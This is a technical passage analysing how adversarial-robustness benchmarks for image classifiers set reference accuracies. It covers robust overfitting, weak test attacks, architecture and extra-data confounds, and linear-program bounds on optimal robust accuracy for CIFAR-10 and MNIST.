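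Close agreement between runs is no evidence against a large shared error. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, networks trained on two-step PGD averaged 3.77% accuracy at the most severe of four attack strengths on CIFAR-10. This is well below random guessing, yet the standard deviation was only 0.02. On CIFAR-100, the low-compute method FreeAT scored 0.00% with no spread at the two most severe strengths, so a benchmark that reported only the spread would have presented these scores as its most precise references. Multi-step PGD training reached 10.93% and 4.13% at the same strengths.

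Poor training, limited capacity and poor tuning all lower the reference accuracy. Missing data does too, if acc* covers everything an architecture can compute, not only what it learns from the standard training set. When Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, added extra images labelled by a standard classifier, the best robust accuracy of a PreAct-ResNet-18 under PGD rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. They also found that smooth learning-rate schedules gave a lower peak than a schedule with sudden drops, the kind Dai and colleagues use.

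The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, matters most when training is short. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained with the Muon optimiser for 10 to 15 passes through the data classified 40–44% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under every attack in a set, compared with 25–35% when trained with SGD, the standard optimiser. The accuracy of reference models trained only briefly would therefore depend heavily on the optimiser.

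Training at a larger ε than the test uses, as ATA allows, seems to add little accuracy under attack at the usual limit. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tried this with ReBAT, an existing method, by raising ε from 8/255 to 10/255 partway through training. The best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.72% to 50.91%, while clean accuracy dropped by 4.5 points.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

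Training for longer does not reliably raise a reference that is too low. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and then declines, even as robustness on the training images keeps improving. This robust overfitting, as they called it, is slower than catastrophic overfitting and also happens with multi-step attacks. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, so people were used to training for as long as they could.

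Converted from error rates to accuracies, some of their results under PGD are:

| Dataset and attack | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, using the final network as the reference would put it 14% below the best accuracy under ℓ∞ but only 4% below under ℓ2. The error also varies within one attack type. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared ℓ∞ strengths from 2/255 to 8/255 and found more severe robust overfitting at the larger ones. References taken from final networks would therefore be too low mainly under hard attacks, and an average of ratios would give those attacks too much weight.

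This may have affected ATA. Kang and colleagues trained for 90 passes on ImageNet-100 and 200 on CIFAR-10, and they don't mention choosing among checkpoints (versions of a network saved during training) in their training details. If they kept the final networks, ATA is probably too low, especially at the severe strengths.

Dai and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This introduces a small upward error, because that checkpoint scored highest partly by chance on those pictures. Choosing on a validation set, made up of pictures held out from both training and testing, avoids the error. When Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 pictures this way, the chosen checkpoint had a test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Choosing on the test set therefore added about 0.2 points, while choosing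 any good checkpoint instead of the last one can add eight.

The 0.2 points may not carry over to recipes whose accuracy fluctuates more during training. With the extra pictures, the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' network varied by several points from one pass to the next, even late in training. It averaged 52.9% over the last five passes, against a best of 59.8%. A peak in such a noisy curve could reflect a better network or just chance, and the only way to find out would be to test the network on new pictures.

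The reported accuracy of many defences has the same upward error. Rice and colleagues showed that the published result for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, depended on a checkpoint chosen on the test set. When the defence and the reference both have this error, it partly cancels in the ratio.

With some newer recipes, it hardly matters whether one uses the best or the final checkpoint. ReBAT's best and final networks had 50.72% and 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. This doesn't hold for every recipe; the Muon runs still often lost a lot of robustness by the last checkpoint.

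### Weak test attacks

If the test attack misses some of a network's mistakes, the reference accuracy comes out too high. Pan and Yao tested each of their ResNet-18s with both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255, so their results show by how much. The last two columns below use the network with averaged parameters as the reference. LIET is a fast method that trains on single-step attacks.

| Network | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Score under PGD | Score under AutoAttack |
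|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 46.74% | 44.33% | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| LIET | 56.12% | 49.99% | 103.4 | 99.0 |
| PGD training with averaged parameters | 54.28% | 50.49% | 100 | 100 |

PGD, the weaker attack, overestimates accuracy by 2.4 to 6.1 points. This is far more than the spread between seeds, and the error is present in every seed. Much of the error cancels in the scores because the defence and the reference are tested with the same attack, but some remains because its size depends on how each network was trained. For example, LIET scores higher than the reference under PGD but slightly lower under AutoAttack.

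Running the same search for longer doesn't fix this. For the network with averaged parameters, going from 20 to 50 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by 0.11 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.68. So the similar results that Kang and colleagues found with 50 and 200 steps show that their search had converged, but they don't show that it had found the worst changes.

A weak attack is especially harmful when the estimate is the best result from several seeds, checkpoints or recipes, because that result will tend to come from the network on which the attack fails most. One of Pan's collapsed runs had 25.62% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 7.57% under AutoAttack. A healthy run would beat it under either attack, but under three-step PGD a collapsed network can reach 86% and would then have the highest accuracy.

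The ℓp references in MultiRobustBench probably don't have large errors of this kind, because their test uses two strong components of AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues also found that repeating AutoAttack with four different seeds barely changes its results. The StAdv and ReColor tests are more worrying, because each is a single search of 20 steps and there is no stronger standard test to compare it with.

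### The sign of the total error

If acc* means the best accuracy against the exact attack on the test set, the errors add up as follows:

reference − acc* = − training shortfall + mistakes the test attack missed + noise.

The shortfall is acc* minus the reference network's accuracy against the exact attack. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set makes it slightly smaller, but that gain would be an overestimate for new images. The shortfall and the missed mistakes can't be negative, and we can't fully measure either. A better training recipe gives a probable lower bound on the shortfall, and a stronger attack gives one on the missed mistakes.

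The reference accuracy is 54.28% under 20-step PGD, and at least 3.79 points of it come from mistakes that PGD missed and AutoAttack found. The reference would be 3.7 points too low if the best possible ResNet-18 kept 58% accuracy against the exact attack, and 4.3 points too high if it kept 50%. Pan and Yao's measurements don't rule out either case.

To prove whether the estimate is too low or too high, we would need either a network with a proven accuracy above the reference or a proof that no network in the class can reach it. Without such a proof, the evidence can still favor one answer. If the class includes every architecture, 54.28% is very likely too low, because the RobustBench leader keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a better attack would have to lower that by 19 points to change the conclusion. For ResNet-18 alone the question is open, and for StAdv and ReColor there is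 hardly any evidence either way.

### Noise in the stability constant

Seed noise is a minor problem for most competitiveness ratios but a serious one for the stability constant, which divides by tiny differences between reference errors. We can partly reconstruct these denominators. With 10,000 test pictures, a mean over three references moves in steps of a third of 0.01 points. The four constants for ℓ2-trained defences are 457.71, 904.71, 940.29 and 1,110. All of them fit a denominator of 0.0233 points, which is seven pictures out of the 30,000 classifications that three reference networks make between them. The accuracy changes would then be 10.68, 21.11, 21.94 and 25.90 points. (Doubling or tripling all these figures fits equally well.)

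If σ is 0.15 points for single runs, the difference between two means of three runs has a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/3), or 0.12 points, which is five times the reconstructed denominator. With new seeds, the same two reference errors could easily be 0.12 points apart, which would reduce the ratio from 457.71 to 89. They could also be equal, which would make the ratio infinite.

Even then, the constant would probably stay large, because another pair of attacks would set the maximum. If 150 pairs qualify for the comparison and their differences in difficulty are spread evenly between 0 and 3 points, the smallest difference will be about 0.02 points by chance alone. Adding attacks to the benchmark creates more pairs, so it can raise a defence's constant even if the defence's accuracy declines just as smoothly as before.

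Bringing the standard error down to 0.0233 points by adding seeds would take about 83 runs per attack, or 15,000 networks for 180 attacks. It would be simpler to drop the division and report the largest change in accuracy between attacks whose reference errors are within 3 points of each other. Seed noise would then matter only for pairs close to the 3-point limit.

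## When the score measures the architecture instead of the defence

Of the 16 defences in MultiRobustBench, seven are ResNet-18s, like the reference networks, seven are WRN-28-10s (residual networks with 28 layers and ten times the basic width), and two are ResNet-50s. Dai and colleagues divide the accuracy of all 16 by that of a ResNet-18, so, as they point out, the score also captures gains from a change of architecture. The top three defences on average CR are all WRN-28-10s, so this caveat affects the entries that people look at first. It also applies to UAR, since Kang and colleagues fix their reference architectures too, to keep comparisons consistent.

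The ResNet-18 denominator doesn't quite fit the formal definition of the competitiveness ratio. The optimum in that definition is the best accuracy in a class H, which Dai and colleagues introduce as the class of functions that the defence's own learning algorithm can output. Read literally, the definition compares a WRN-28-10 defence with the best possible WRN-28-10, but in practice the defence is compared with a much smaller network.

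### Splitting the score in two

Separating the two influences takes a matched reference, a network with the same architecture and training data as the defence but adversarially trained on the attack used in the test. If m is its accuracy and r is the accuracy of the ResNet-18 reference, then under a single attack

acc(h, P) / r = [ acc(h, P) / m ] × [ m / r ].

The first factor is the defence's accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy its architecture reaches when trained directly on P. The second is how much better or worse that architecture does than a ResNet-18 trained the same way.

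Suppose a wide network has 42% accuracy under an attack, while its matched reference has 56% and the ResNet-18 reference has 50%. The network's score is 84 (42/50), which is the product of its accuracy relative to the matched reference (42/56 = 0.75) and the matched reference's accuracy relative to the ResNet-18 reference (56/50 = 1.12). A ResNet-18 defence that also reached 75% of its reference would score 75, so the wide network's nine-point lead comes entirely from its architecture.

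An error in the matched reference shifts credit between the two factors without changing the score. If better training could bring the matched reference in the example to 60%, the first factor would fall to 0.70 and the second would rise to 1.20, but the score would still be 84. A poorly trained matched reference therefore makes the method look better and the architecture look worse than they are.

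The split is exact for one attack but not for an average over several. Take a defence whose first factor is 0.9 under one attack and 0.5 under another, with architecture factors of 1.2 and 0.8. Its average CR is 74, but the two average factors, 0.7 and 1.0, multiply to only 70. The other four points are the covariance: this architecture helps most under the attack where the method also does best. UAR has no such remainder within an attack type, because a ratio of sums splits exactly:

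Σ acc / Σ r = (Σ acc / Σ m) × (Σ m / Σ r).

### Network size in MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues tested whether large networks do well against a small reference. They trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, three runs of each, on LPIPS, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes separately, and scored them all against the usual ResNet-18 references. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher CR than the two larger networks, whichever attack the networks had trained on. In further runs with a mixture of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, ResNet-34 had the highest average CR and ResNet-18 the highest worst-case CR.

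Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types they see in training. The ℓ∞ runs fit this explanation fairly well, since ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the small networks but a lower CR. The LPIPS runs fit it less well, because the larger networks had lower clean accuracy, and their worst-case CR was lower even under LPIPS attacks, the only type they trained on. Overfitting to LPIPS attacks should have helped against them. The larger networks may have trained less well because all four sizes used the same recipe.

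The pattern also reversed under StAdv warps and ReColor colour shifts, where the larger LPIPS-trained networks tended to have higher worst-case CR.

These runs don't separate the two factors. A ResNet-101 trained on LPIPS changes might do badly under elastic warps because its robustness transfers poorly, or because the architecture does badly under elastic warps even when trained on them. Distinguishing these explanations would require ResNet-101s trained on elastic warps, and the benchmark has none.

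The factors can also have opposite effects on the score. For example, a large network might reach 55% when trained on the test attack, while a ResNet-18 reaches 50%. A defence trained on another attack might keep 60% of that accuracy on the large network and 70% on the ResNet-18. With the ResNet-18 as the fixed reference, the scores are then 66 and 70. The gap is only four points, although the large network's robustness carries over ten points worse, because its better architecture makes up the rest. With other numbers, the large network could score higher. A fixed reference can therefore overrate a large network or, if that architecture is hard to train, make a good method look poor.

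### Extra training pictures

Training data affects the score in the same way as architecture, since the references are trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 training set. The leaderboard allows a fairly clean comparison because it lists Madaan, Shin and Hwang's method on a WRN-28-10 both with and without extra data. About four points of the top score come from the extra images and the self-training procedure that uses them.

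Dai and colleagues ran the experiment on a ResNet-18, which removes architecture from the comparison. They trained on LPIPS changes, and each batch had 150 original images and 350 synthetic ones drawn from a pool of a million. Average CR rose to 69.14, which is 1.38 points above the top leaderboard entry, and they call it state of the art. But they also say these scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard, because the runs used weaker ℓp attacks to save time. If the weaker attacks raised the 60 ℓp ratios by just over four points on average, that alone would produce the lead.

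The comparison with the same ResNet-18 without extra pictures is safer, because both networks faced the same tests. It shows an uneven gain. Worst-case CR improved under the LPIPS, ℓp and JPEG attacks, did not improve under elastic warps, and dropped considerably under StAdv and ReColor. For networks trained on ℓ2 changes, the extra pictures lowered the overall worst-case CR.

A matched reference would also have to train on the synthetic pictures, which would probably make it more accurate. For example, the extra pictures that Rice and colleagues used multiplied the best robust accuracy of a similar network by 1.12. If extra data raised a defence's accuracy under that attack by the same factor, its CR would rise, but its accuracy as a fraction of the matched reference's would not change.

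Without adversarial training, data also changed the 2019 score more than architecture did. Kang and colleagues found mUARs of 12.0 for an ordinary ResNet-18, 12.8 for the very small SqueezeNet, 13.2 for a ResNet-50 and 13.4 for a ResNeXt-101. Training the ResNeXt on about a billion pictures raised its score to 19.0. All of these scores are too low to be much of a guide to how the architectures would compare after adversarial training.

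### What a redesign can gain against a known attack

The factor m/r concerns networks trained on the attack they face, and most published work on architecture and robustness studies this case. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues as showing that larger networks can be more robust to ℓp attacks. More recent comparisons mostly agree. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that an adversarially trained wide network had higher accuracy under attack than an adversarially trained ResNet-50. However, it also found that changing the training settings affected the size and variety of successful attacks more than changing the architecture did.

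Parts of the architecture other than its size also affect the score. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) kept the ResNet-18 layout and the training method fixed and changed only the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 43.11% with a function called ELU, 51.37% with the standard ReLU and 54.79% with a new function whose curvature they had tuned. The ELU network's accuracy was thus 0.84 times that of the ReLU network, and the new function's was 1.07 times, although a leaderboard could list all three networks as "ResNet-18".

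Each figure comes from a single run, and Yu and colleagues chose the new function's curvature after training about 150 networks. If single runs vary by 0.2 points, luck would add about half a point to the best of 150, far less than the gain of 3.4. They also trained a WRN-28-10 with another method, and it was only slightly more robust than the ResNet-18. In this study, the choice of curve mattered at least as much as a large increase in width.

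How much a redesign seems to help depends on the test attack. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, compared small modules that researchers insert into an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The factors below are relative to the plain network:

| Network | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Factor under PGD | Factor under AutoAttack |
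|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 49.12% | 44.28% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With a module that suppresses some channels | 50.02% | 43.40% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| With a module that adjusts high and low frequencies | 49.92% | 46.14% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| With A3, their own module | 58.66% | 47.28% | 1.19 | 1.07 |

The channel module raises accuracy under PGD but lowers it under AutoAttack. A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent advantage comes from mistakes that PGD failed to find. This is a reason to be cautious about the network-size runs in MultiRobustBench, which used ten-step PGD for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

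A3 also comes with two new loss functions, so even the 3.0 points aren't a pure effect of architecture. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, separated training from architecture more carefully. Their method starts with a narrow ResNet-18 and widens it during training, adding width wherever a layer seems most heavily used. It also adds a term to the loss that keeps training stable. Accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 was:

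| Training | Final architecture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 51.70% |
| Guided widening only | Modified ResNet-18 | 53.28% |
| Stabilised training | ResNet-18 | 56.05% |
| Stabilised training, widened in a fixed order | ResNet-18 | 56.52% |
| Full GRAPE method | Modified ResNet-18 | 56.94% |

With the first network as the reference, the full method scores 110. Stabilised training on the unchanged architecture scores 108 and accounts for 4.35 of the 5.24 points gained. Ye and colleagues treat the fixed-order network as the clearest evidence that widening during training matters, because it ends up as an ordinary ResNet-18 and still beats standard training by almost five points. But that network was also trained with the stabilising term, and it beats stabilised training alone by only 0.47 points, which could easily be noise between runs.

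The table also shows that the gain from a change can depend on what else has changed. Guided widening adds 1.58 points to standard training but only 0.89 to stabilised training. The shares of a combined gain credited to method and architecture therefore depend on which is changed first.

In extreme cases, a method works on one architecture and fails on another. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that the single-step method R-FGSM coped with changes of 8/255 on the small PreAct-ResNet-18, but its accuracy under attack fell to 0.00% on a WideResNet-34. The same wide network reached 53.70% when trained on ten-step PGD. No single architecture factor could therefore predict R-FGSM's result on the large network from its result on the small one.

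Public rankings also mix the effects of architecture and defence. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench. The top one is a WRN-94-16, but WRN-70-16s appear at ranks 5 and 43, and a smaller WRN-28-10 is at rank 9, so a large architecture evidently isn't enough for a high rank.

People who design architectures have the opposite problem. *NERO-Net* (2026), a paper on automated search for robust architectures, argues that earlier searches often relied on adversarial training, which makes it hard to isolate what the architecture contributed.

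### Fixed or matched references

The best argument for a fixed reference is that someone choosing a network to deploy wants the one that classifies the most attacked pictures correctly, whether its robustness comes from the architecture or the training method. A fixed reference also puts every defence on one scale and needs training only once.

Matched references alone would give a misleading ranking for this purpose. A tiny network that keeps 27% accuracy when its matched reference keeps 30% would score 90, while the wide network from the earlier example scores 75 with 42% accuracy. Developers could also raise their scores by picking an architecture that responds badly to adversarial training.

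It also isn't always clear which architecture the reference should have. If A3 counts as part of the architecture, the matched reference must contain the module, and the defence gets no credit for it. If A3 counts as part of the defence, the matched reference is a plain ResNet-18, and the defence gets all the credit. Both choices are reasonable, so a benchmark would need to state its rule in advance.

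The argument for matched references is that a fixed-reference score does not show whether an improvement came from the training method or from a wider network. A paper that proposes a training method implies that other people will gain by using it, but a reader who applies the method to a ResNet-18 will not get an improvement that came from the wider network.

The main obstacle is the compute needed for training. If Dai and colleagues trained separate references for every attack strength, a full set takes 543 networks. Matching the other two architectures on the leaderboard would then take another 1,086, most of which need much more compute than a ResNet-18. Defences that use extra data would need further sets. The recipe may also need new settings for each architecture, as the tests on WideResNet-34 did. Extra seeds add little under a single attack, so training one network per attack instead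 of three would cut the total by two thirds. A benchmark could also train matched references for only a few strengths of each attack type, which would be enough to show whether m/r is closer to 0.9 or 1.2.

A remedy that takes much less compute is to compare defences only with others that share their architecture and data. Wang and colleagues did this in part, comparing their multi-attack method with a leaderboard entry on each of four architectures, but they did not match the training attacks.

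Comparing their method's scores across architectures is less informative. Its average CR was ten points lower on a PreAct-ResNet-18 than on a ResNet-18. The two differ mainly in the order of operations within each block, which is unlikely to lower the CR that much. The method fine-tunes networks that have already had some training, and its clean accuracy was within two points of the leaderboard entry's on every architecture. Different starting networks or settings may have caused most of the difference in CR.

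A benchmark that reported both scores would let readers see the method and the architecture separately. Here are three invented defences under one attack, with a ResNet-18 reference of 50%:

| Defence | Accuracy | Matched reference | Score with ResNet-18 reference | Score with matched reference | Architecture factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network | 42% | 56% | 84 | 75 | 1.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 50% | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
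| Tiny network | 27% | 30% | 54 | 90 | 0.60 |

The wide network is the better choice for someone who needs a model today, but the other two are better choices for someone looking for a method to develop further. If the ResNet-18 defence kept its 80% share on the wide network, it would reach 44.8% and beat the current leader. R-FGSM's collapse shows that such a share doesn't always carry over, but a single training run would settle whether this one does.

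## Computing the true optimum on a finite dataset

A matched reference is still a trained network, so a better training recipe might beat it. If the classifier can be any function from images to labels, researchers can compute the optimal accuracy without training anything. They need a finite list of images and a way to check which perturbation sets overlap, because such a classifier has to make mistakes only where differently labelled images have overlapping sets. Dai, Ding and colleagues worked out the method for any number of classes in 2023.

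### From overlaps to a linear program

Dai and colleagues record the overlaps in a conflict hypergraph. Each labelled picture is a vertex, and a hyperedge is a set of pictures, all from different classes, whose perturbation sets share at least one image. With ten classes, a hyperedge can contain up to ten pictures.

Let p_v be the weight of picture v, usually 1 divided by the number of pictures. The classifier may answer at random, and q_v is the lowest probability of the correct answer that it gives anywhere in v's perturbation set. Its robust accuracy is the sum of p_v·q_v. At an image that several pictures share, the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, so the q values of those pictures can add up to at most 1. The best accuracy is therefore the solution of

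maximise Σ p_v·q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every picture and Σ (v in e) q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e.

A single picture counts as a hyperedge, so each q_v is at most 1. The optimization problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

The solution is an upper limit that some classifier achieves. For any input image, take the set of all dataset images whose perturbation sets contain it. The classifier gives each class a probability equal to the largest q value among the images from that class in this set. The images that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the remainder can go to any class.

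Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value, and here the dual describes the attacker. The attacker puts a weight on each hyperedge so that the weights on the hyperedges containing any given picture add up to at least its p_v, and tries to keep the total weight small. If the weights satisfy this condition, no classifier can have an accuracy above their total.

For ℓ2 attacks, the hyperedges can be found geometrically. Two images conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, and a larger group conflicts if a ball of radius ε can contain all of it. For ℓ∞ attacks, checking pairs is enough, because the perturbation sets are boxes with parallel sides, and such boxes all share a point if every two of them overlap. No comparably simple test exists for StAdv warps or LPIPS attacks, which limits the method's use for a benchmark with many attack types.

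### Three pictures from three classes

In a simple example, a dataset contains three equally weighted images, one from each of three classes, and any two are the same distance s apart. Under an ℓ2 attack, the balls of radius ε around the images don't overlap while ε is below 0.5s, so the optimal accuracy is 100%. Each pair of balls overlaps once ε reaches 0.5s, but all three share a point only once ε reaches about 0.58s.

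Between those two strengths there are three constraints, one for each pair:

q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1, q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1.

Adding the three pairwise constraints gives 2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ≤ 3, so the accuracy, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3, is at most 1/2. The coin-flipping classifier from the earlier three-picture example reaches this bound, with every q equal to 1/2. The attacker's side gives the same value, since a weight of 1/6 on each pair covers every picture and totals 1/2. If all three pictures share an image, the constraint becomes q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1 and the optimum drops to 1/3.

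With unequal weights, the optimal accuracy is max(p₁, p₂, p₃, 1/2) if the overlaps are only in pairs and max(p₁, p₂, p₃) if there is a common overlap. Dai and colleagues mistakenly print both expressions as formulas for the optimal loss. A classifier that always gives the label of the heaviest picture is right with probability max(p₁, p₂, p₃), so if one picture has 90% of the weight, the optimal loss is 10%, but the printed formulas give 90%. With equal weights, the mistake doesn't change the result in the pairwise case, because accuracy and loss are both 1/2. With a common overlap, the correct loss is 2/3, but the printed formula gives 1/3.

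Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, also get a loss of 2/3 in an example with a common overlap. In their example, moving one of the three points away by an arbitrarily small distance separates it from both of the others, and the optimal loss immediately falls to 1/3. A single picture has little influence in a dataset of thousands, but many overlaps can begin at the same ε. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, computed the optimum for 200 handwritten digits from MNIST and found that under ℓ∞ attacks the loss rises in steps because the distances between digits cluster around certain values.

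### Matching pairs, and bounds for ten classes

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) had already solved the two-class problem, which is much easier because every conflict is between two pictures. If conflicting pictures are paired so that none belongs to two pairs, any deterministic classifier makes at least one mistake on each pair. The largest possible number of pairs equals the smallest possible number of mistakes. If 2,000 cats and 2,000 horses allow at most 300 such pairs, the optimum is 3,700 correct out of 4,000, or 92.5%. Random answers can't improve on this with two classes, although they can with three, as the triangle shows.

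The exact calculation is infeasible with ten classes. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images per class, so about 10³⁷ sets of images could be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore bound the optimum from above and below.

A truncated hypergraph keeps only the hyperedges with at most two, three or four pictures. Dropping constraints can't lower the optimum of the linear program, so the truncated program gives an upper bound on the true optimum. This bound is also the exact optimum of a game that is easier for the classifier, in which the attacker must give it a short list of classes that includes the right one.

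The Caro-Wei bound is a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. Suppose we draw the pictures in random order and keep each one that comes before all the pictures it conflicts with. No two of the kept pictures conflict, so a deterministic classifier can classify them all correctly. A picture with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), and the average of these probabilities is an accuracy that some classifier must reach. Dai and colleagues improve the bound by drawing pictures with unequal probabilities, taken from the pairs-only linear program.

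They also tried computing the optimum for each pair of classes and combining the 45 results, but this limit was much looser. Their running times for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks with ε = 4 were:

| Method | What it says about the optimal accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between two pictures | At most this high | 188 seconds |
| Conflicts of up to three | At most this high, sometimes tighter | 2.9 hours |
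| Conflicts of up to four | At most this high, sometimes tighter | Over a day, unfinished |
| Two-class optima combined | At most this high, but loose | 328 seconds |
| Caro-Wei | At least this high | 192 seconds |

The extra hours of computation improve the bound almost not at all at moderate strengths. At ε = 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million conflicts between three pictures and 10 million between four, but including them did not change the bound. A conflict between three pictures matters only if the pairs-only solution gives them q values that add up to more than 1, as in the triangle. In the three-class tests, such conflicts had a visible effect only once the optimal loss exceeded about 40%. At small ε the upper and lower bounds nearly meet, so the optimum is known quite precisely even though nobody has solved the full problem. The Caro-Wei bound becomes loose at about ε = 3 on MNIST and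 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

### How far apart the classes are

At the usual benchmark attack strengths, the computed optimum is close to 100% because images from different classes are far apart. Dai and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance from each training image to the nearest one in another class. On CIFAR-10, the class averages range from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. With the usual limit of 0.5, two images conflict only if they are within 1.0 of each other. Even with a limit of 2.5, the most severe ℓ2 attack in MultiRobustBench, they conflict only if they are within 5.

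For ℓ∞ attacks the separation is even larger. Bhagoji and colleagues compared classes 3 and 7 of CIFAR-10 (cats and horses), using 2,000 training pictures of each, and found an optimal loss of zero for changes of up to 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. On MNIST the optimal accuracy stayed near 100% almost until 0.5, the size at which an attack can turn every picture the same grey.

If acc* is 100% for every attack, putting these optima into the competitiveness ratio just gives the raw accuracy, and the score no longer adjusts for difficulty. The training pictures hardly overlap, so overlaps can't explain why a reference network's accuracy falls as ε rises from 0.125 to 2.0. The reference networks measure a different kind of difficulty, which is how hard it is to *learn* to resist an attack.

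The optimal loss and the results of adversarial training can even rank datasets in opposite orders. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) found in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* that, for two classes with 5,000 pictures each, the optimal loss stays at zero up to an ℓ2 limit of about 3 on MNIST and about 4 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is the easier dataset by that measure. But in the 2019 experiments, adversarial training stopped working beyond 3.8 on MNIST and beyond only 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

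### How far trained networks fall short

The clearest multi-class comparison uses 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, birds and ships. Dai and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on them with TRADES and attacked it with the adaptive-step PGD from AutoAttack. At a strength where the optimum is near 100%, the network scored not much more than 40%. Always answering "ship" would score 33%. They measured accuracy on the training pictures, so the shortfall of nearly 60 points comes from failing to fit those pictures rather than from failing to generalise to new ones.

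They looked for a cause but did not find one. Larger networks helped only at ε = 1, the smallest strength in that test. At ε = 3 they removed the pictures that even the optimal classifier can't always get right, in case these were disrupting the training, but accuracy over the full training set fell from 43% to 36%. Plain PGD training, which MultiRobustBench uses for its ℓ2 references, did worse than TRADES on MNIST and could not fit the CIFAR-10 pictures at any strength they tried. At large ε, the networks often did no better than guessing. Some references for severe attacks may have the same problem, in which case their low accuracy would reflect the training more than the attack.

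For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues compared the optimum with the highest certified accuracies on a leaderboard. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which someone has proved that no permitted change causes a mistake.

| Dataset | ℓ2 limit | Best certified accuracy | Optimum on the training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 73% | About 100% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 56% | About 100% |
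| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40% | About 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 20% | About 100% |

The paper gives the optimal loss as 0 in all four rows. For MNIST at 2.0, that 0 must be rounded, since the paper's appendix reports a loss of 0.45% for the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone. The gaps in the table also overstate the networks' weakness somewhat, because a network can resist attacks on a picture even when nobody has proved that it does.

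Networks come closer to the optimum when both are measured by cross-entropy, the loss that training reduces. The program keeps the same constraints, but the classifier now minimises the average of −log q_v. For three equally weighted pictures with a common overlap, the minimum is ln 3, or about 1.10. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the two-class version in 2021 with an algorithm up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver, and García Trillos and García Trillos extended the theory to more classes and other losses. In the 2021 study, the minimum loss on a two-class task from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, was 0.401 at an ℓ2 limit of 5.0. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 0.451, and training on softened versions of the optimal classifier's answers lowered this to 0.419.

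In that study, a ResNet-50 had a cross-entropy of 0.387 on the training pictures, which is below 0.401, the minimum any classifier can achieve against the exact attack on the same pictures. This is probably because the study measured the loss with AutoAttack, which searches for misclassifications rather than maximizing the loss. An exact optimum can therefore reveal a weak attack, which a reference model cannot do. However, it almost never will for accuracies at ordinary attack strengths, because no measured accuracy can exceed an optimum of 100%.

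### What the gap contains

The distance between a computed optimum and a reference network's test accuracy has several parts. Some of it arises on the training pictures, because the architecture is too limited or because training fails to find good parameters. The rest is a failure to generalise. The planes, birds and ships are a case where the training pictures account for nearly everything. Bhagoji and colleagues report the opposite case for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 1.0. Its training loss under attack went to zero, which matches the optimum, but its accuracy on attacked test pictures was only just above 50%. (If this was the two-class task used in the rest of the paper, that is about as good as guessing.)

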